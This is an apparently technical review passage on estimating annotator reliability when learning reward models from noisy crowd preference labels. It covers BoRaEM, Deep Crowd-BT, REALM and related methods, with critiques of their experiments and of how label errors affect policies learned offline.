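Joint estimation introduces a problem of scale. Under the Boltzmann model, a reward gap of 1 judged by a worker with b = 0.5 gives the same probability as a gap of 2 judged by a worker with b = 0.25. Doubling all the rewards and halving all the reliabilities therefore leaves every probability unchanged. BoRaEM rescales the rewards so that their root mean square is 1 and adjusts the reliabilities to match, while Hosseini and colleagues divide every reliability by the largest one. In Crowd-BT, q cannot fully compensate for a change in d, because q limits how often workers agree even on the easiest comparisons. But q and d are still hard to separate near a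 tie, as with a constant flip rate.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy has the highest return. But in methods that weigh reward against something else, such as DPO or pessimistic algorithms that subtract a fixed penalty for unfamiliar behaviour, an arbitrary choice of scale changes how cautious the policy is.

Reversing the overall sign is much more dangerous. If every reward and every b changes sign, each product bd stays the same, so the labels fit equally well. The same happens in Crowd-BT if every reward changes sign and every q becomes 1 − q. Training on the reversed rewards would push the policy towards the worst behaviour. The usual remedy, as in Dawid–Skene, is to start by assuming that the majority is right. BoRaEM does this by giving every worker a starting b of 0.8. A few very active workers who answer in reverse could still outweigh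 many honest but less active ones, because the majority is of labels rather than workers. A small set of trusted test items is a safer guide, and Chen and colleagues' original version of Crowd-BT used one to set the workers' starting values.

### BoRaEM

BoRaEM fits the Boltzmann model to a fixed list of items, each with its own reward. This is difficult because the model multiplies reliabilities by rewards, so the likelihood can have several peaks. The logistic function also prevents solving for either the reliabilities or the rewards with a simple formula.

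An auxiliary variable removes this further obstacle. For each label, let z be the worker's reliability times the reward gap in favour of the chosen item, so that the label's probability is σ(z). A result from Bayesian statistics rewrites this probability as

σ(z) = ½ exp(z/2) × the average of exp(−ωz²/2)

where ω is a random variable with a *Pólya–Gamma* distribution. If ω were known, the logarithm of the label's probability would be z/2 − ωz²/2 plus a constant, which is a parabola in z. BoRaEM replaces the unknown ω with its expected value under the current estimates:

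κ = tanh(z/2) / (2z), or ¼ if z = 0

The parabola peaks at z = 1/(2κ), so a label pulls its z towards 2 if z is currently 0, and towards 2.6 if z is currently 2. Fitting all the labels becomes a least-squares problem, which BoRaEM solves by alternating between two updates.

The first update holds the rewards fixed and calculates each worker's reliability:

b = Σd / (2Σκd²)

The sums run over the worker's labels, and d is now the reward of the chosen item minus that of the rejected one. Suppose a worker with a current b of 0.8 has labelled one clear pair, with a gap of 2, and three close pairs, each with a gap of 0.5. If the worker gets only a close pair wrong, b becomes 1.23. If the worker gets only the clear pair wrong, b becomes −0.25, so the method would start to reverse the labels of someone who was right three times out of four. In practice, BoRaEM adds 1 to Σκd², which pulls the estimates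 for workers with few labels towards zero. This changes the two estimates to 0.62 and −0.12.

The second update holds the reliabilities fixed and finds the rewards by solving a system of linear equations, one per item. Each label raises the chosen item's reward and lowers the rejected item's in proportion to the worker's b, so a guesser's labels have no effect and those of a worker with negative b count in reverse. When two items have nearly equal rewards, the information a label gives about the reward is proportional to b², so a worker with b = 0.5 must provide four times as many labels as one with b = 1 to give the same information. BoRaEM repeats the two updates until they converge, recalculates every κ, and starts again.

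Shejole and colleagues prove that under certain conditions every local optimum of the alternating stage is close to that stage's global optimum. They treat the stage as recovering a table with a row for each worker and a column for each item, where each entry is the worker's reliability times the item's reward. For the method as a whole, they show only that the likelihood rises with each round and that the estimates approach a stationary point, which may not be the best solution.

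Even the result for a single stage needs conditions that don't hold in practice. The theorem assumes that all rewards lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so an ideal worker would choose the better item at most 55% of the time, whereas BoRaEM scales the rewards to a root mean square of 1. The proof also assumes that no worker's comparisons form a loop, such as A–B, B–C and C–A, which limits each worker to fewer comparisons than there are items. But the proof's constants require more than a million comparisons for every combination of a worker and an item, which contradicts this limit. The case for BoRaEM therefore rests on its experimental results.

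Shejole and colleagues tested it on two sets of crowd comparisons with known answers. In one, 4,091 workers made 250,249 judgements of which of two photographed people was older. In the other, 624 workers made 11,763 judgements of which of two passages was harder to read. The table shows how often the fitted rewards put two items in the right order:

| Method | Faces | Passages | Running time, faces |
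|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 79.0% | 68.0% | 0.9 seconds |
| Crowd-BT | 79.2% | 70.0% | 138 seconds |
| BoRaEM | 79.2% | 69.6% | 6.6 seconds |

Estimating reliability hardly helped on the faces, probably because the people who collected the data had already removed workers who failed obvious test items. It gained almost two points on the passages. The results give little reason to prefer the Boltzmann model to Crowd-BT for accuracy, but BoRaEM was about 20 times faster. The benefit of estimating reliability grew when the researchers added artificial spammers to the faces data, up to 44% of the enlarged crowd. The three methods based on scaled reward gaps, including BoRaEM, held up best, followed by Crowd-BT and Factor-BT, while ordinary Bradley–Terry became much less accurate.

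Estimating reliability can also make rankings worse. In simulations with 100 items and 500 workers whose reliabilities lay between 0 and 1, ordinary Bradley–Terry ranked the items better than BoRaEM and Crowd-BT when there were few comparisons. The smallest test had 2,000 comparisons, or four per worker. Even if the rewards were known exactly, 20 labels on pairs with a reward gap of 1 would estimate b for a worker with b = 0.5 with a standard error of 0.46, so the worker could easily be mistaken for someone who guesses. With 100 labels, the standard error falls to 0.21. A project in which 100 workers share 2,000 comparisons has only 20 labels per worker, which is near the minimum the method can use.

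In another simulation, the workers' reliabilities ranged evenly from −1 to 1, and BoRaEM still ranked the items well. This is puzzling because there was no reliable majority to determine the sign, so starting every worker at 0.8 should have reversed the ranking in about half the runs. Shejole and colleagues also report that starting all workers at a negative value worked as well as starting them at the corresponding positive value, although under the update formulas this should exactly reverse every reward. Their experiments probably chose the sign in some additional way, and a project without known answers might not be able to do the same.

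For batch reinforcement learning, BoRaEM's larger limitation is that it learns one reward per item instead of a function of states and actions, so it cannot score recorded steps that no worker has judged. A neural reward model can use the same two reliability formulas, and Deep Crowd-BT and Hosseini and colleagues' TriTrust build on them.

### Reliability that depends on the topic

A worker may judge walking well and hand movements badly, so a single number can be too high for one and too low for the other. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, replace b with a function of the two clips in the comparison. They simulated four teachers who each judged one region of the state space well and became less reliable further away from it. The program they trained, PEBBLE, learned online and got each label either from a random teacher or from the teacher with the most expertise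 on that comparison. The table gives average final returns over five runs:

| Who labels, and which pairs | Balancing a pole | Walker |
|---|---|---|
| Random teacher, uncertain pairs | 396 | 259 |
| Most expert teacher, uncertain pairs | 756 | 890 |
| Most expert teacher, similar clips | 580 | 950 |
| Most expert teacher, both criteria | 794 | 939 |

Pairs were "uncertain" if several reward models disagreed on them. Daniels-Koch and Freedman also tried pairs of similar clips because no teacher is an expert on comparisons between clips from different regions. But similar clips may reveal little about the reward, which could explain the lower return on the pole task. The pole results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of around 200 to 340, so only the improvement on Walker is clear.

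The experiment gave the program the teachers' true expertise, which nobody would know for real people, and let it choose who answered each question. With a fixed set of labels, a researcher can only give less weight to labels from annotators who lacked expertise, which recovers less information than asking an expert in the first place. A project that is still collecting labels can use the algorithms in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman et al., 2026), which choose when to ask and whom. These algorithms beat simpler strategies in paper recommendation and COVID-19 vaccine testing.

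Czempin and colleagues (2025) learn the expertise from fixed data. As Hosseini and colleagues describe it, their method trains a neural reward model together with a reliability for each annotator that varies with the situation. The method restricts reliability to zero or more, which rules out a reversed solution if the annotators are honest, and uses a trusted subset of the data to choose which version of the model to keep. The setting is a contextual bandit, where a policy makes one choice per situation without affecting later ones. The study therefore leaves open how errors in the estimated expertise would affect a policy for a multi-step task.

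Letting reliability vary also makes the scale problem worse. Suppose 62% of labels favour the faster of two walks. The reward gap could be 0.5 if workers judge speed perfectly (b = 1), or 1 if they judge it half as well. If everyone's reliability can differ between speed and balance, the two scales are undetermined separately. We can then learn from the labels that faster is better and steadier is better, but not how much extra speed makes up for a loss of balance, which Walker's policy depends on. An annotator with the same reliability on both would link the two scales, but we can't identify such a person from the labels alone.

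More restricted models need less data. Liu and colleagues mention one in which reliability varies only between types of context and another that predicts reliability from information about the annotator, such as background. But if each annotator had labelled 20 comparisons, even a division into five topics would leave only four labels per annotator on each topic.

### Joint estimation for language models

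RE-PO, the method of *Robust Preference Optimization* (2025), applies expectation–maximisation to language models. It treats the correctness of each label as hidden. One step estimates the probability that each label is correct, and the other trains the language model with these probabilities as weights. Under the Crowd-BT model, if P is the language model's current probability for the recorded choice, Bayes' rule gives

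P(label is correct) = qP / (qP + (1 − q)(1 − P))

For an annotator with q = 0.8, a label with P = 0.73 has a 92% chance of being correct, and a label with P = 0.27 has a 60% chance. If q is only 0.6, the second figure falls to 36%. A label that contradicts the language model therefore has more influence when it comes from an annotator with a good record. However, a mistaken language model can lead the procedure to give low weight to annotators who are right, so the procedure depends on a reasonable starting point.

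Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, use a similar idea to train language models on crowd answers to questions with K possible answers:

P(label) = w × P(the model gives this answer) + (1 − w)/K

In REALM, an annotator with expertise w = 1 follows the model's probabilities, and one with w = 0 guesses. With two possible answers, this is equivalent to Crowd-BT with q = (1 + w)/2. Since w cannot be negative, q cannot fall below one half. REALM can therefore ignore annotators who reverse their answers, but it cannot learn from their labels.

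Using real crowd labels with one annotator per comment, REALM raised a language model's accuracy at recognising personal attacks in Wikipedia comments from 84.7% to 92.4%. Ghiasvand and colleagues had combined the 150 workers who agreed most with the correct answers and the 150 who agreed least, so the gain would probably be smaller with an ordinary crowd. With all the labels for each comment, REALM reached 93.5%, compared with 91.6% for training on Dawid–Skene labels. On a dataset about emotions, where trained raters were all similarly good, REALM made almost no difference.

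REALM can also learn each annotator's expertise on each task separately if the tasks are known. In a simulation with three tasks, each annotator was right 90% of the time on one task and 10% of the time on each of the other two. The largest model answered 61.4% of test questions correctly with REALM, 54.9% without it, and 64.8% when trained on the correct answers.

REALM estimates expertise (w) poorly when there are only two options, as in most preference data. On PIQA, a set of two-way questions about everyday physics, it gave an annotator who was right 90% of the time a w of 0.28 when the other two annotators were right only 10% of the time. The correct value was 0.8, because random guesses are right half the time. On datasets with three to five options, its estimates for equally accurate annotators were between 0.81 and 0.99. Ghiasvand and colleagues explain that guesses are hardest to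 distinguish from the model's predictions when there are two options. The model's errors may also contribute. A model that is right on 66% of questions, as their medium-sized one was on PIQA, agrees with a 90% accurate annotator only about 63% of the time. If the model is also fully confident, the best-fitting w is about 0.26. REALM still ranked the annotators in the right order, so its estimates are more useful for comparing annotators than for measuring their accuracy.

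The PIQA test also shows how outside information can determine the sign. With two options, an annotator who is right 10% of the time is reversing the answers, so the two bad annotators supported the reversed answers more strongly than the good one supported the correct ones. When training ignored the annotators' identities, the largest model learned many of the reversed answers and scored 26%, well below chance. With REALM it scored 76%, almost as high as with correct labels. The language model could probably answer many of the questions correctly before this training, which let REALM identify the good annotator early. Consistent with this, the medium-sized model scored only about 40% when the expertise estimates adapted slowly, compared with 66% when they adapted quickly. A new reward network for Walker starts without any such ability, so it would need trusted test items or a reliable majority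 to get the sign right.

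## Deep Crowd-BT, a reward model for batch learning from crowds

Zhang and Kashima designed Deep Crowd-BT to train a new reward network on crowd labels when nothing is known about the workers beyond their identity numbers. Their paper, a 2021 preprint that they presented at a machine learning conference in 2022, was the first to directly address noisy crowd labels in batch reinforcement learning. They think others had overlooked the problem because online experiments often used recruited collaborators, whose labels were good.

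Deep Crowd-BT extends Crowd-BT, which gives each worker a single probability of reporting the right preference, whatever the comparison. Zhang and Kashima objected that Crowd-BT ignores co-labels, the other workers' answers to the same comparison, which help to show whether a label is right. They also objected that a limited budget has to cover many different trajectories, so each comparison gets only a few labels and chance has a large influence on them. Deep Crowd-BT therefore estimates a separate reliability for every label.

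### The two networks

The first network is an ordinary reward model, with convolutional layers for processing images if the states are video game screens. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the model's average rewards on the two clips into P, the probability that the first clip is better.

The second network outputs the label's reliability, α, which lies between 0 and 1. The probability F of the label "first" then has the same form as in Crowd-BT, with α in place of the worker's q:

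F = αP + (1 − α)(1 − P)

The reliability network has three inputs:

- **The annotator.** Each worker has an *embedding*, a list of numbers that training adjusts to capture that worker's labelling habits.
- **The co-labels.** The other workers who labelled the comparison form three groups, according to whether they answered "first", "equal" or "second". The network receives the average embedding of each group, or zeros for an empty group.
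- **The reward model's prediction, P.**

Zhang and Kashima argue that a label deserves more trust if it agrees with those of other credible annotators, and that "equal" contradicts another annotator's "second" less than "first" does. They include P because a label's reliability also depends on how difficult the comparison is. For example, "equal" is less believable when one clip is much better. P also draws on all annotators' labels, which should reduce the effect of chance in the few labels each comparison gets.

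The label is not an input, so the network can't directly compare it with the co-labels, and the estimated α is the same whichever answer the worker gave. Including the label would be worse, because the network could set α to 1 whenever the label agreed with P and to 0 whenever it didn't. Any reward model that made confident predictions would then fit the labels well, however wrong it was.

### Training

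The loss for one label is the standard one with F in place of P, and ties again count as y = ½:

loss = −[y log F + (1 − y) log(1 − F)]

For a tie, this loss is lowest when F = ½, which happens if either P or α is one half. The loss is therefore the same whether the two clips are equally good or the worker is guessing. If the reward model wrongly predicts a large gap between two clips, a careful worker's answer of "equal" will push the estimate of that worker's α toward one half, the value for a guesser.

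In preliminary experiments, the reward network tended to output large values. Zhang and Kashima therefore added a penalty for each clip, where G is the clip's average reward:

penalty = −log σ(G) − log σ(−G)

The penalty for a clip with reward G is the loss from two imaginary comparisons, one won and one lost, with a clip whose reward is 0. It is lowest, 1.39, at G = 0 and rises to 2.25 at G = 2 and 5.01 at G = 5. Two standard penalties on the size of the network's weights further reduce overfitting.

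The initial phase of training treats all labels as correct. The reward network learns from the plain Bradley–Terry loss, while the reliability network learns to output 0.99 for every label. Training then alternates between updating the reward network for a number of steps, with the embeddings and the reliability network fixed, and updating the embeddings and the reliability network, with the reward network fixed.

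The initial phase matters because reversed rewards could fit the labels equally well, as in other joint estimation methods. Starting with α near 1 favours the solution in which most labels are right.

### One comparison with three conflicting labels

Suppose the reward network currently gives the first of two walks an average reward 1 higher than the second's, so P is 0.73. Worker A answers "first", B "equal" and C "second". To estimate the reliability of A's label, the reliability network takes as input A's embedding, zeros for the "first" group because nobody else gave that answer, B's embedding for "equal", C's embedding for "second", and 0.73.

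In the initial phase, the three labels average out to a tie and pull the gap towards zero. Suppose the reliability network later gives A's label an α of 0.9 and the other two labels 0.6. The table shows how hard each label then pushes the gap between the two walks:

| Worker | Label | Push in the initial phase | α | F | Push later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | first | up 0.269 | 0.9 | 0.685 | up 0.230 |
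| B | equal | down 0.231 | 0.6 | 0.546 | down 0.007 |
| C | second | down 0.731 | 0.6 | 0.546 | down 0.087 |
| Total | | down 0.693 | | | up 0.136 |

The labels that first shrank the gap now widen it. If C's label also had an α of 0.9, it would lower the gap by 0.499, and the total would again be negative.

Next, training holds P at 0.73 and updates the reliability network. The loss decreases if α rises for A's label, falls for C's, and moves towards one half for B's tie. These updates change the workers' embeddings, so they also affect the estimated reliability of every other label that A, B and C gave, and of labels by other workers who judged the same comparisons.

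### How reliability estimates can confirm a wrong reward

The α of C's label can fall below one half. At 0.4, C's answer "second" would count as evidence for the first clip and push the gap up by 0.07. This does no harm if the first clip really is better, but otherwise a label that could have corrected the reward model supports its mistake instead.

In Crowd-BT, a worker's other labels limit this damage, because a single q has to fit all of them. Deep Crowd-BT can lower α for only some of a worker's labels. Suppose workers answer "second" 80% of the time for a certain kind of comparison, and they are right. The following two explanations fit equally well:

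| | P | α | Probability of "second" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second clip is better, labels mostly right | 0.1 | 0.875 | 80% |
| First clip is better, labels mostly wrong | 0.9 | 0.125 | 80% |

A sufficiently flexible reliability network can arrive at the second explanation by lowering α wherever the co-labels contradict P. The learned reward could then have the wrong sign for one kind of behaviour, such as a lunge before a fall, and the right sign elsewhere. An overall accuracy check could easily miss this. A more useful check would be to find comparisons in which most labels contradict the reward model and have a low α, and ask an expert to judge a sample of them.

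Hosseini and colleagues showed in simulations that this kind of feedback can ruin the whole reward estimate. They jointly estimated a reward and a signed reliability for each annotator, using labels from three accurate annotators and one who guessed. When the reward model started with large random reward gaps between trajectories, only 18% of 200 runs recovered the true reward. When all gaps started at zero, every run recovered it, because the accurate majority determined the direction of the first updates. Deep Crowd-BT's initial phase should give similar protection, but it can't help with behaviour that the reward model still scores wrongly when the phase ends.

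Evidence on real labels comes from a related method. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, adapted RIME, which drops or reverses labels that strongly contradict the reward model, to fixed data. They compared it with an ordinary reward network that also scored each step separately. The locomotion and maze tasks used labels from 100 crowd workers, and the manipulation tasks used labels from ten annotators:

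| Tasks | Ordinary network | RIME on fixed data |
|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, average score | 60.7 | 67.3 |
| Mazes, average score | 25.6 | 30.8 |
| Manipulation, average success | 62.7% | 62.5% |

The researchers argue that RIME discarded informative close comparisons in the manipulation tasks, where the labels were fairly consistent. That is plausible, but the average success rates are almost identical. They also report that RIME did worse on most locomotion recordings from near-expert policies, but in their own scores it did at least as well as the ordinary network on all three. On real labels, judging labels by the model's own predictions often helped and did little harm on average. Part of the gain may have come from using three reward networks instead of one.

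### The Atari experiment

Zhang and Kashima tested Deep Crowd-BT on four Atari games: Breakout, Seaquest, Enduro and BeamRider. They used public recordings of another program learning to play, so the data include both poor and skilful play. They drew 50,000 clips of 30 steps from each game and paired them at random.

To control the error rates, they used 2,500 simulated annotators. Each had a fixed accuracy drawn from a Beta(7, 3) distribution, which has a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.14. An annotator who made an error chose one of the two wrong answers at random. On a pair with a clear winner, an average annotator was therefore right 70% of the time, answered "equal" 15% of the time and chose the worse clip 15% of the time.

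Each annotator labelled at most 20 comparisons, and each comparison had at most ten annotators, for at most 50,000 labels in total. Even if all the right answers were known, estimating a 70% accurate annotator's accuracy from 20 labels would give a standard error of 0.10, which is not much less than the spread in accuracy between annotators.

Zhang and Kashima then used the learned rewards to train policies with QR-DQN, an algorithm that estimates the distribution of possible returns instead of only the average. They trained each policy for 12.5 million updates and measured its average return per game. They repeated the experiment on three sets of trajectories and compared Deep Crowd-BT with two simpler methods. One fitted a plain Bradley–Terry model to all the labels, and the other fitted it to the majority vote for each comparison.

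| Game | Plain Bradley–Terry, final return | Majority vote, final return |
|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | below Deep Crowd-BT | below Deep Crowd-BT |
| Enduro | below Deep Crowd-BT | below Deep Crowd-BT |
| Breakout | below Deep Crowd-BT | close to Deep Crowd-BT |
| BeamRider | close to Deep Crowd-BT | close to Deep Crowd-BT |

Policies also improved fastest with Deep Crowd-BT in all four games. This saves computing time, and it could matter more in a real batch problem, where nobody can run the policy to check whether it needs more training. Zhang and Kashima plot the returns but give no table of final scores. They ran only three repeats, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

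It is unclear how much of Deep Crowd-BT's advantage came from handling label errors better. If every comparison had ten labels, the majority vote would be right about 97% of the time, leaving few errors to explain its lower returns on Seaquest and Enduro. With only three labels per comparison, it would be right about 82% of the time, leaving more errors to correct. The methods may also have overfitted to different degrees or produced rewards of different sizes, which can affect how quickly QR-DQN learns. The experiment did not include a policy trained on error-free labels, which would have shown how much of the performance lost to noise each method recovered. It also lacked a control run with wrong rewards, which the next section discusses.

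### What the extra inputs contributed

Zhang and Kashima then removed inputs from the reliability network in two of the games. Without co-labels and P, the network's only input is the annotator's identity, which makes the method equivalent to Crowd-BT with a neural reward model.

| Inputs to the reliability network | Breakout | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator, co-labels and P (full model) | good | good |
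| Annotator and P | worse than the full model | about the same as the full model |
| Annotator only (Crowd-BT) | slightly better than the full model | clearly worse than the full model |

The results do not fully support Zhang and Kashima's conclusion that the value of each input may depend on the task and that combining the inputs overcomes their separate drawbacks. In each game, one of the simpler versions did about as well as the full model or slightly better. Co-labels helped only on Breakout, and Zhang and Kashima tested them only together with P, so their separate effect is unknown. The other two games did not include Crowd-BT, so it is unclear whether Deep Crowd-BT's advantage there came from its new inputs or just from estimating reliability.

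The simulation should have favoured Crowd-BT. Each annotator was equally accurate on easy and hard comparisons and erred independently of the others, so co-labels and P carried no information about an annotator's chance of making a mistake. Apart from the treatment of ties, it was correct to model each annotator with a single number. This fits the result on Breakout, which Zhang and Kashima attribute to the simpler model overfitting less. The result on Seaquest is harder to explain, and they leave the reasons to future work. P may have stabilised the estimates when each annotator had only 20 labels.

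Real people make more mistakes on close comparisons, so P could be more useful with human labels than in this test. However, if many workers share a mistake, co-labels would make it look reliable. The simulation did not include shared mistakes, and no annotator was designed to be hostile. Only about 1% of annotators had an accuracy below one third, the rate expected from guessing randomly among three answers. The experiment therefore can't show whether Deep Crowd-BT would detect people who deliberately reverse their answers.

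The comparisons also covered little of the recorded play. Zhang and Kashima write that each game had 50 million states and actions, and that the comparisons covered only 50,000 of them. They probably mean 50,000 clips, which would contain 1.5 million steps, or 3% of the data. With ten labels for every comparison, the budget would allow only 5,000 comparisons, covering at most 0.6%. The reward network has to generalise to the remaining steps, and modelling the annotators better does not directly solve that.

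### What later work took up

One chapter of Zhang's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Human Guidance*, combines Deep Crowd-BT with work on asking annotators for the difference in rank between two items. Such answers could add information about the size of the gap, which is missing from a simple choice between the items.

Zhang and Kashima had also left open the question of which comparisons to label. Erskine and colleagues studied it, but only for an agent that could practise the task. The evidence so far is discouraging for recorded trajectories with real crowd labels. Zhou and Biyik used the crowd labels from Yuan, Hao and colleagues, and none of their methods did better with actively chosen comparisons than with random ones. They left handling several annotators to future work.

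Chhan and colleagues objected that learning from recordings alone may limit the reward to behaviour in the recordings, and chose online learning for Crowd-PrefRL instead.

Hosseini and colleagues describe Deep Crowd-BT and Crowd-PrefRL as the methods closest to their TriTrust, which needs no repeated labels. They tested neither, but they did test Crowd-BT's formula with the same reward network as TriTrust. In an online experiment on Walker with two accurate annotators, two guessers and one adversary, Crowd-BT's formula reached a return of about 850 and later fell to about 700, while TriTrust stayed near 950. Deep Crowd-BT uses the same formula, so it might have similar trouble with adversaries, although its extra inputs could change the result. Deep Crowd-BT already lets an annotator's reliability vary with the situation, whereas TriTrust gives each annotator one reliability for all comparisons,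 and Hosseini and colleagues leave such variation to future work.

*PrefMoE* learns from fixed recordings and real crowd labels, as Deep Crowd-BT was meant to, but its reward model does not use annotators' identities. Yuan, Wang and colleagues did not compare it with Deep Crowd-BT, which would require several labels per comparison and the worker IDs that the published crowd labels lack. For language models, researchers could already use MultiPref to test whether using co-labels and the reward model's prediction improves on Crowd-BT.

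## How label errors affect the learned policy

Deep Crowd-BT and the other methods described so far are designed to make the learned reward more accurate. A more accurate reward doesn't always give a better policy, because a batch algorithm uses the reward only to choose among behaviours that the recordings cover. Reward errors for behaviour that the algorithm would avoid anyway don't affect the policy.

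### When a wrong reward does no harm

Suppose Walker can take a long stride, shuffle, or lunge forward and fall. The true rewards are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, but the labels contain so many errors that the reward model predicts 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, which is the reverse order. A pessimistic algorithm subtracts a margin from each prediction, here 1/√n for n recordings, and picks the highest result:

| Recordings | Predictions minus margin | Choice | Loss in true reward |
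|---|---|---|---|
| 400 strides, 4 lunges | 0.55, 0.40 | stride | 0 |
| 400 strides, 400 shuffles | 0.55, 0.65 | shuffle | 0.2 |
| 400 strides, 400 lunges | 0.55, 0.85 | lunge | 0.7 |

A reward model that has every comparison backwards leads to the best possible policy with the first set of recordings and the worst possible policy with the third.

High reward-model accuracy does not guarantee a good policy either. If a reward model ranks 100 well-covered gaits perfectly except that it puts the worst one first, the policy adopts the worst gait. The model is still 98% accurate, because only 99 of the 4,950 pairs are in the wrong order.

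Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues compared crowd labels with scripted ones on three simulated tasks (standing, walking and running). They found that policies could perform similarly even when the two sets of labels did not agree strongly.

Overestimated rewards are a particular problem over many steps. A batch algorithm can join the beginning of one recorded walk to the end of another if both pass through similar states. This is called *stitching*, and it allows the algorithm to do better than any single recording. According to *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024), overestimated rewards make the algorithm too optimistic about such combinations. Suppose ten recorded continuations lead from one state, each truly worth 5, and the errors in their predicted values have a standard deviation of 1. The highest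 of the ten predictions is about 6.5 on average, so the algorithm will tend to steer towards this state rather than towards another whose only continuation is worth 6.

*Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning on Explicitly Constrained Policies* traces *reward hacking*, in which a policy exploits mistakes in the reward, to states and actions that the dataset doesn't support. Pessimism helps against that, but not much in the stitching example, where all ten continuations are in the recordings.

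### Three rewards for the same recordings

Yuan and colleagues, who collected the Uni-RLHF crowd labels, also measured how well policies perform when trained with these labels. They trained policies on recordings from D4RL, a public benchmark collection, using three different rewards: the benchmark's own, one learned from scripted labels, and one learned from crowd labels. They used three common batch algorithms. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) estimates values only from recorded actions, conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the values of actions that are missing from the data, and TD3BC penalises the policy for departing from the recorded actions.

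The scores below are averages over several datasets, with three training runs on each. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert one. The reward model was a simple network that assigned a reward to each step separately.

| Tasks and algorithm | Benchmark reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, IQL | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| Locomotion, CQL | 78.3 | 50.9 | 50.1 |
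| Locomotion, TD3BC | 76.5 | 74.8 | 51.9 |
| Mazes, IQL | 57.2 | 58.9 | 55.9 |
| Mazes, CQL | 50.7 | 29.3 | 37.1 |
| Robot hand, IQL | 59.4 | 53.5 | 49.3 |
| Robot hand, CQL | 2.1 | 42.4 | 40.2 |

In the locomotion tasks with IQL, learning the reward from scripted labels instead of using the benchmark's reward lowered the score by 7.9 points, and switching from scripted to crowd labels lowered it by another 0.4. With CQL, the two drops were 27.4 and 0.8 points. Most of the loss therefore came from learning a reward from comparisons rather than from the crowd's mistakes. The scores also somewhat understate how well the crowd labels worked, because they measure return by the benchmark's reward, while the crowd was told to put a steady gait before distance.

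TD3BC seems to be an exception, since it scored 23 points lower with crowd labels than with scripted ones. But when Yuan and colleagues replaced the simple reward network with a transformer, which takes earlier steps into account, TD3BC scored higher with crowd labels (71.8) than with scripted ones (63.3). The TD3BC scores for the benchmark reward are also doubtful. On all three Walker datasets they match the IQL scores to the second decimal, including the standard deviations, so somebody probably copied them by mistake.

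A single training run can greatly change these averages. With IQL and crowd labels, the mean score for hammering in a nail from expert recordings was 91, with a standard deviation of 62. Two runs near 127 and one near 19 would give this mean and standard deviation. If the third run had also reached 127, the average for the robot hand would have been 53.3 instead of 49.3, almost the same as with scripted labels.

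On expert recordings of the robot hand's pen task, CQL scored −1 with the benchmark's reward, but 138 with rewards learned from scripted labels and 121 with rewards learned from crowd labels. The learned rewards can't contain more information about the benchmark's reward than that reward itself, so something else must have helped. Their scale may be the reason, because the simple network's outputs always lie between −1 and 1, and the size of the rewards affects the relative weight of CQL's penalty.

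### A collapse that crowd errors do not explain

The dataset *hopper-medium-replay* shows how badly a policy can fail for reasons other than crowd noise. It contains the varied behaviour of a one-legged robot, Hopper, from many stages of learning. The table gives average scores and standard deviations:

| Reward | IQL | CQL |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 97.4 ± 6.4 | 95.1 ± 5.3 |
| Scripted labels, simple network | 70.1 ± 14.3 | 2.1 ± 0.4 |
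| Scripted labels, transformer | 64.4 ± 21.5 | 2.1 ± 0.5 |
| Crowd labels, simple network | 87.1 ± 6.1 | 1.8 ± 0.0 |
| Crowd labels, transformer | 22.7 ± 0.8 | 53.0 ± 13.0 |

With scripted labels, which contain no human mistakes, CQL did almost as badly as a random policy. A researcher who tested only crowd labels with the simple network might have blamed CQL's low score on worker errors. The transformer raised CQL's score with crowd labels to 53.0 but lowered IQL's from 87.1 to 22.7. The labels were the same in both cases, so their errors alone can't explain the difference.

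Yuan and colleagues report that the reward model predicted labels with high, stable accuracy during training on this dataset and three others, so the reported accuracy did not indicate the collapse. The accuracy may have been high partly because the model had already seen the labels, since Zhou and Biyik found low accuracy on held-out crowd labels.

One possible cause, which Yuan and colleagues did not test, is that comparisons don't determine what constant is added to every learned reward. If most of the learned rewards are negative, falling can raise the total by ending the episode early. This would explain why CQL collapsed on the medium-replay recordings of Hopper and Walker, which end when the robot falls, but not on those of the running cheetah, which all have the same length. Adding a constant to every predicted reward and retraining would be an easy test.

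The collapse also doesn't happen in every run. On Walker's medium-replay dataset, CQL with crowd labels and the simple network averaged 20.6, with a standard deviation of 36.3. Two failed runs at −0.3 and one successful run at about 62 would produce these numbers, in which case the average isn't close to the score of any of the three policies.

The policy also depended on which comparisons the workers judged. With only 100 crowd labels on hopper-medium-replay, IQL scored 42.8 using random pairs and 63.3 using pairs on which several reward models disagreed. This is more encouraging for active selection than Zhou and Biyik's results, although it again comes from three runs.

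### When crowd labels do better

Yuan and colleagues also trained policies for five Atari games, using a discrete-action version of CQL and 2,000 crowd comparisons per game. They avoided recordings of expert play because a program can do well by imitating them without learning a reward.

| Game | Benchmark reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 78.2 ± 7.8 | 62.4 ± 7.8 | 64.5 ± 10.6 |
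| Breakout | 79.9 ± 42.0 | 3.0 ± 1.0 | 33.5 ± 10.8 |
| Enduro | 196.9 ± 4.9 | 189.5 ± 8.3 | 191.5 ± 8.3 |
| Pong | 14.5 ± 2.6 | 18.5 ± 2.2 | 18.6 ± 2.1 |
| Qbert | 11,013 ± 1,656 | 8,171 ± 2,388 | 11,302 ± 313 |

Crowd labels gave a higher average than scripted labels in all five games. If the two kinds of label were equally good, the chance of this would be 1 in 32. But in Boxing, Enduro and Pong the differences are much smaller than the variation between runs, and in Qbert one poor run with scripted labels could account for most of the gap. The difference is clear only in Breakout, where crowd labels still did much worse on average than the benchmark's reward.

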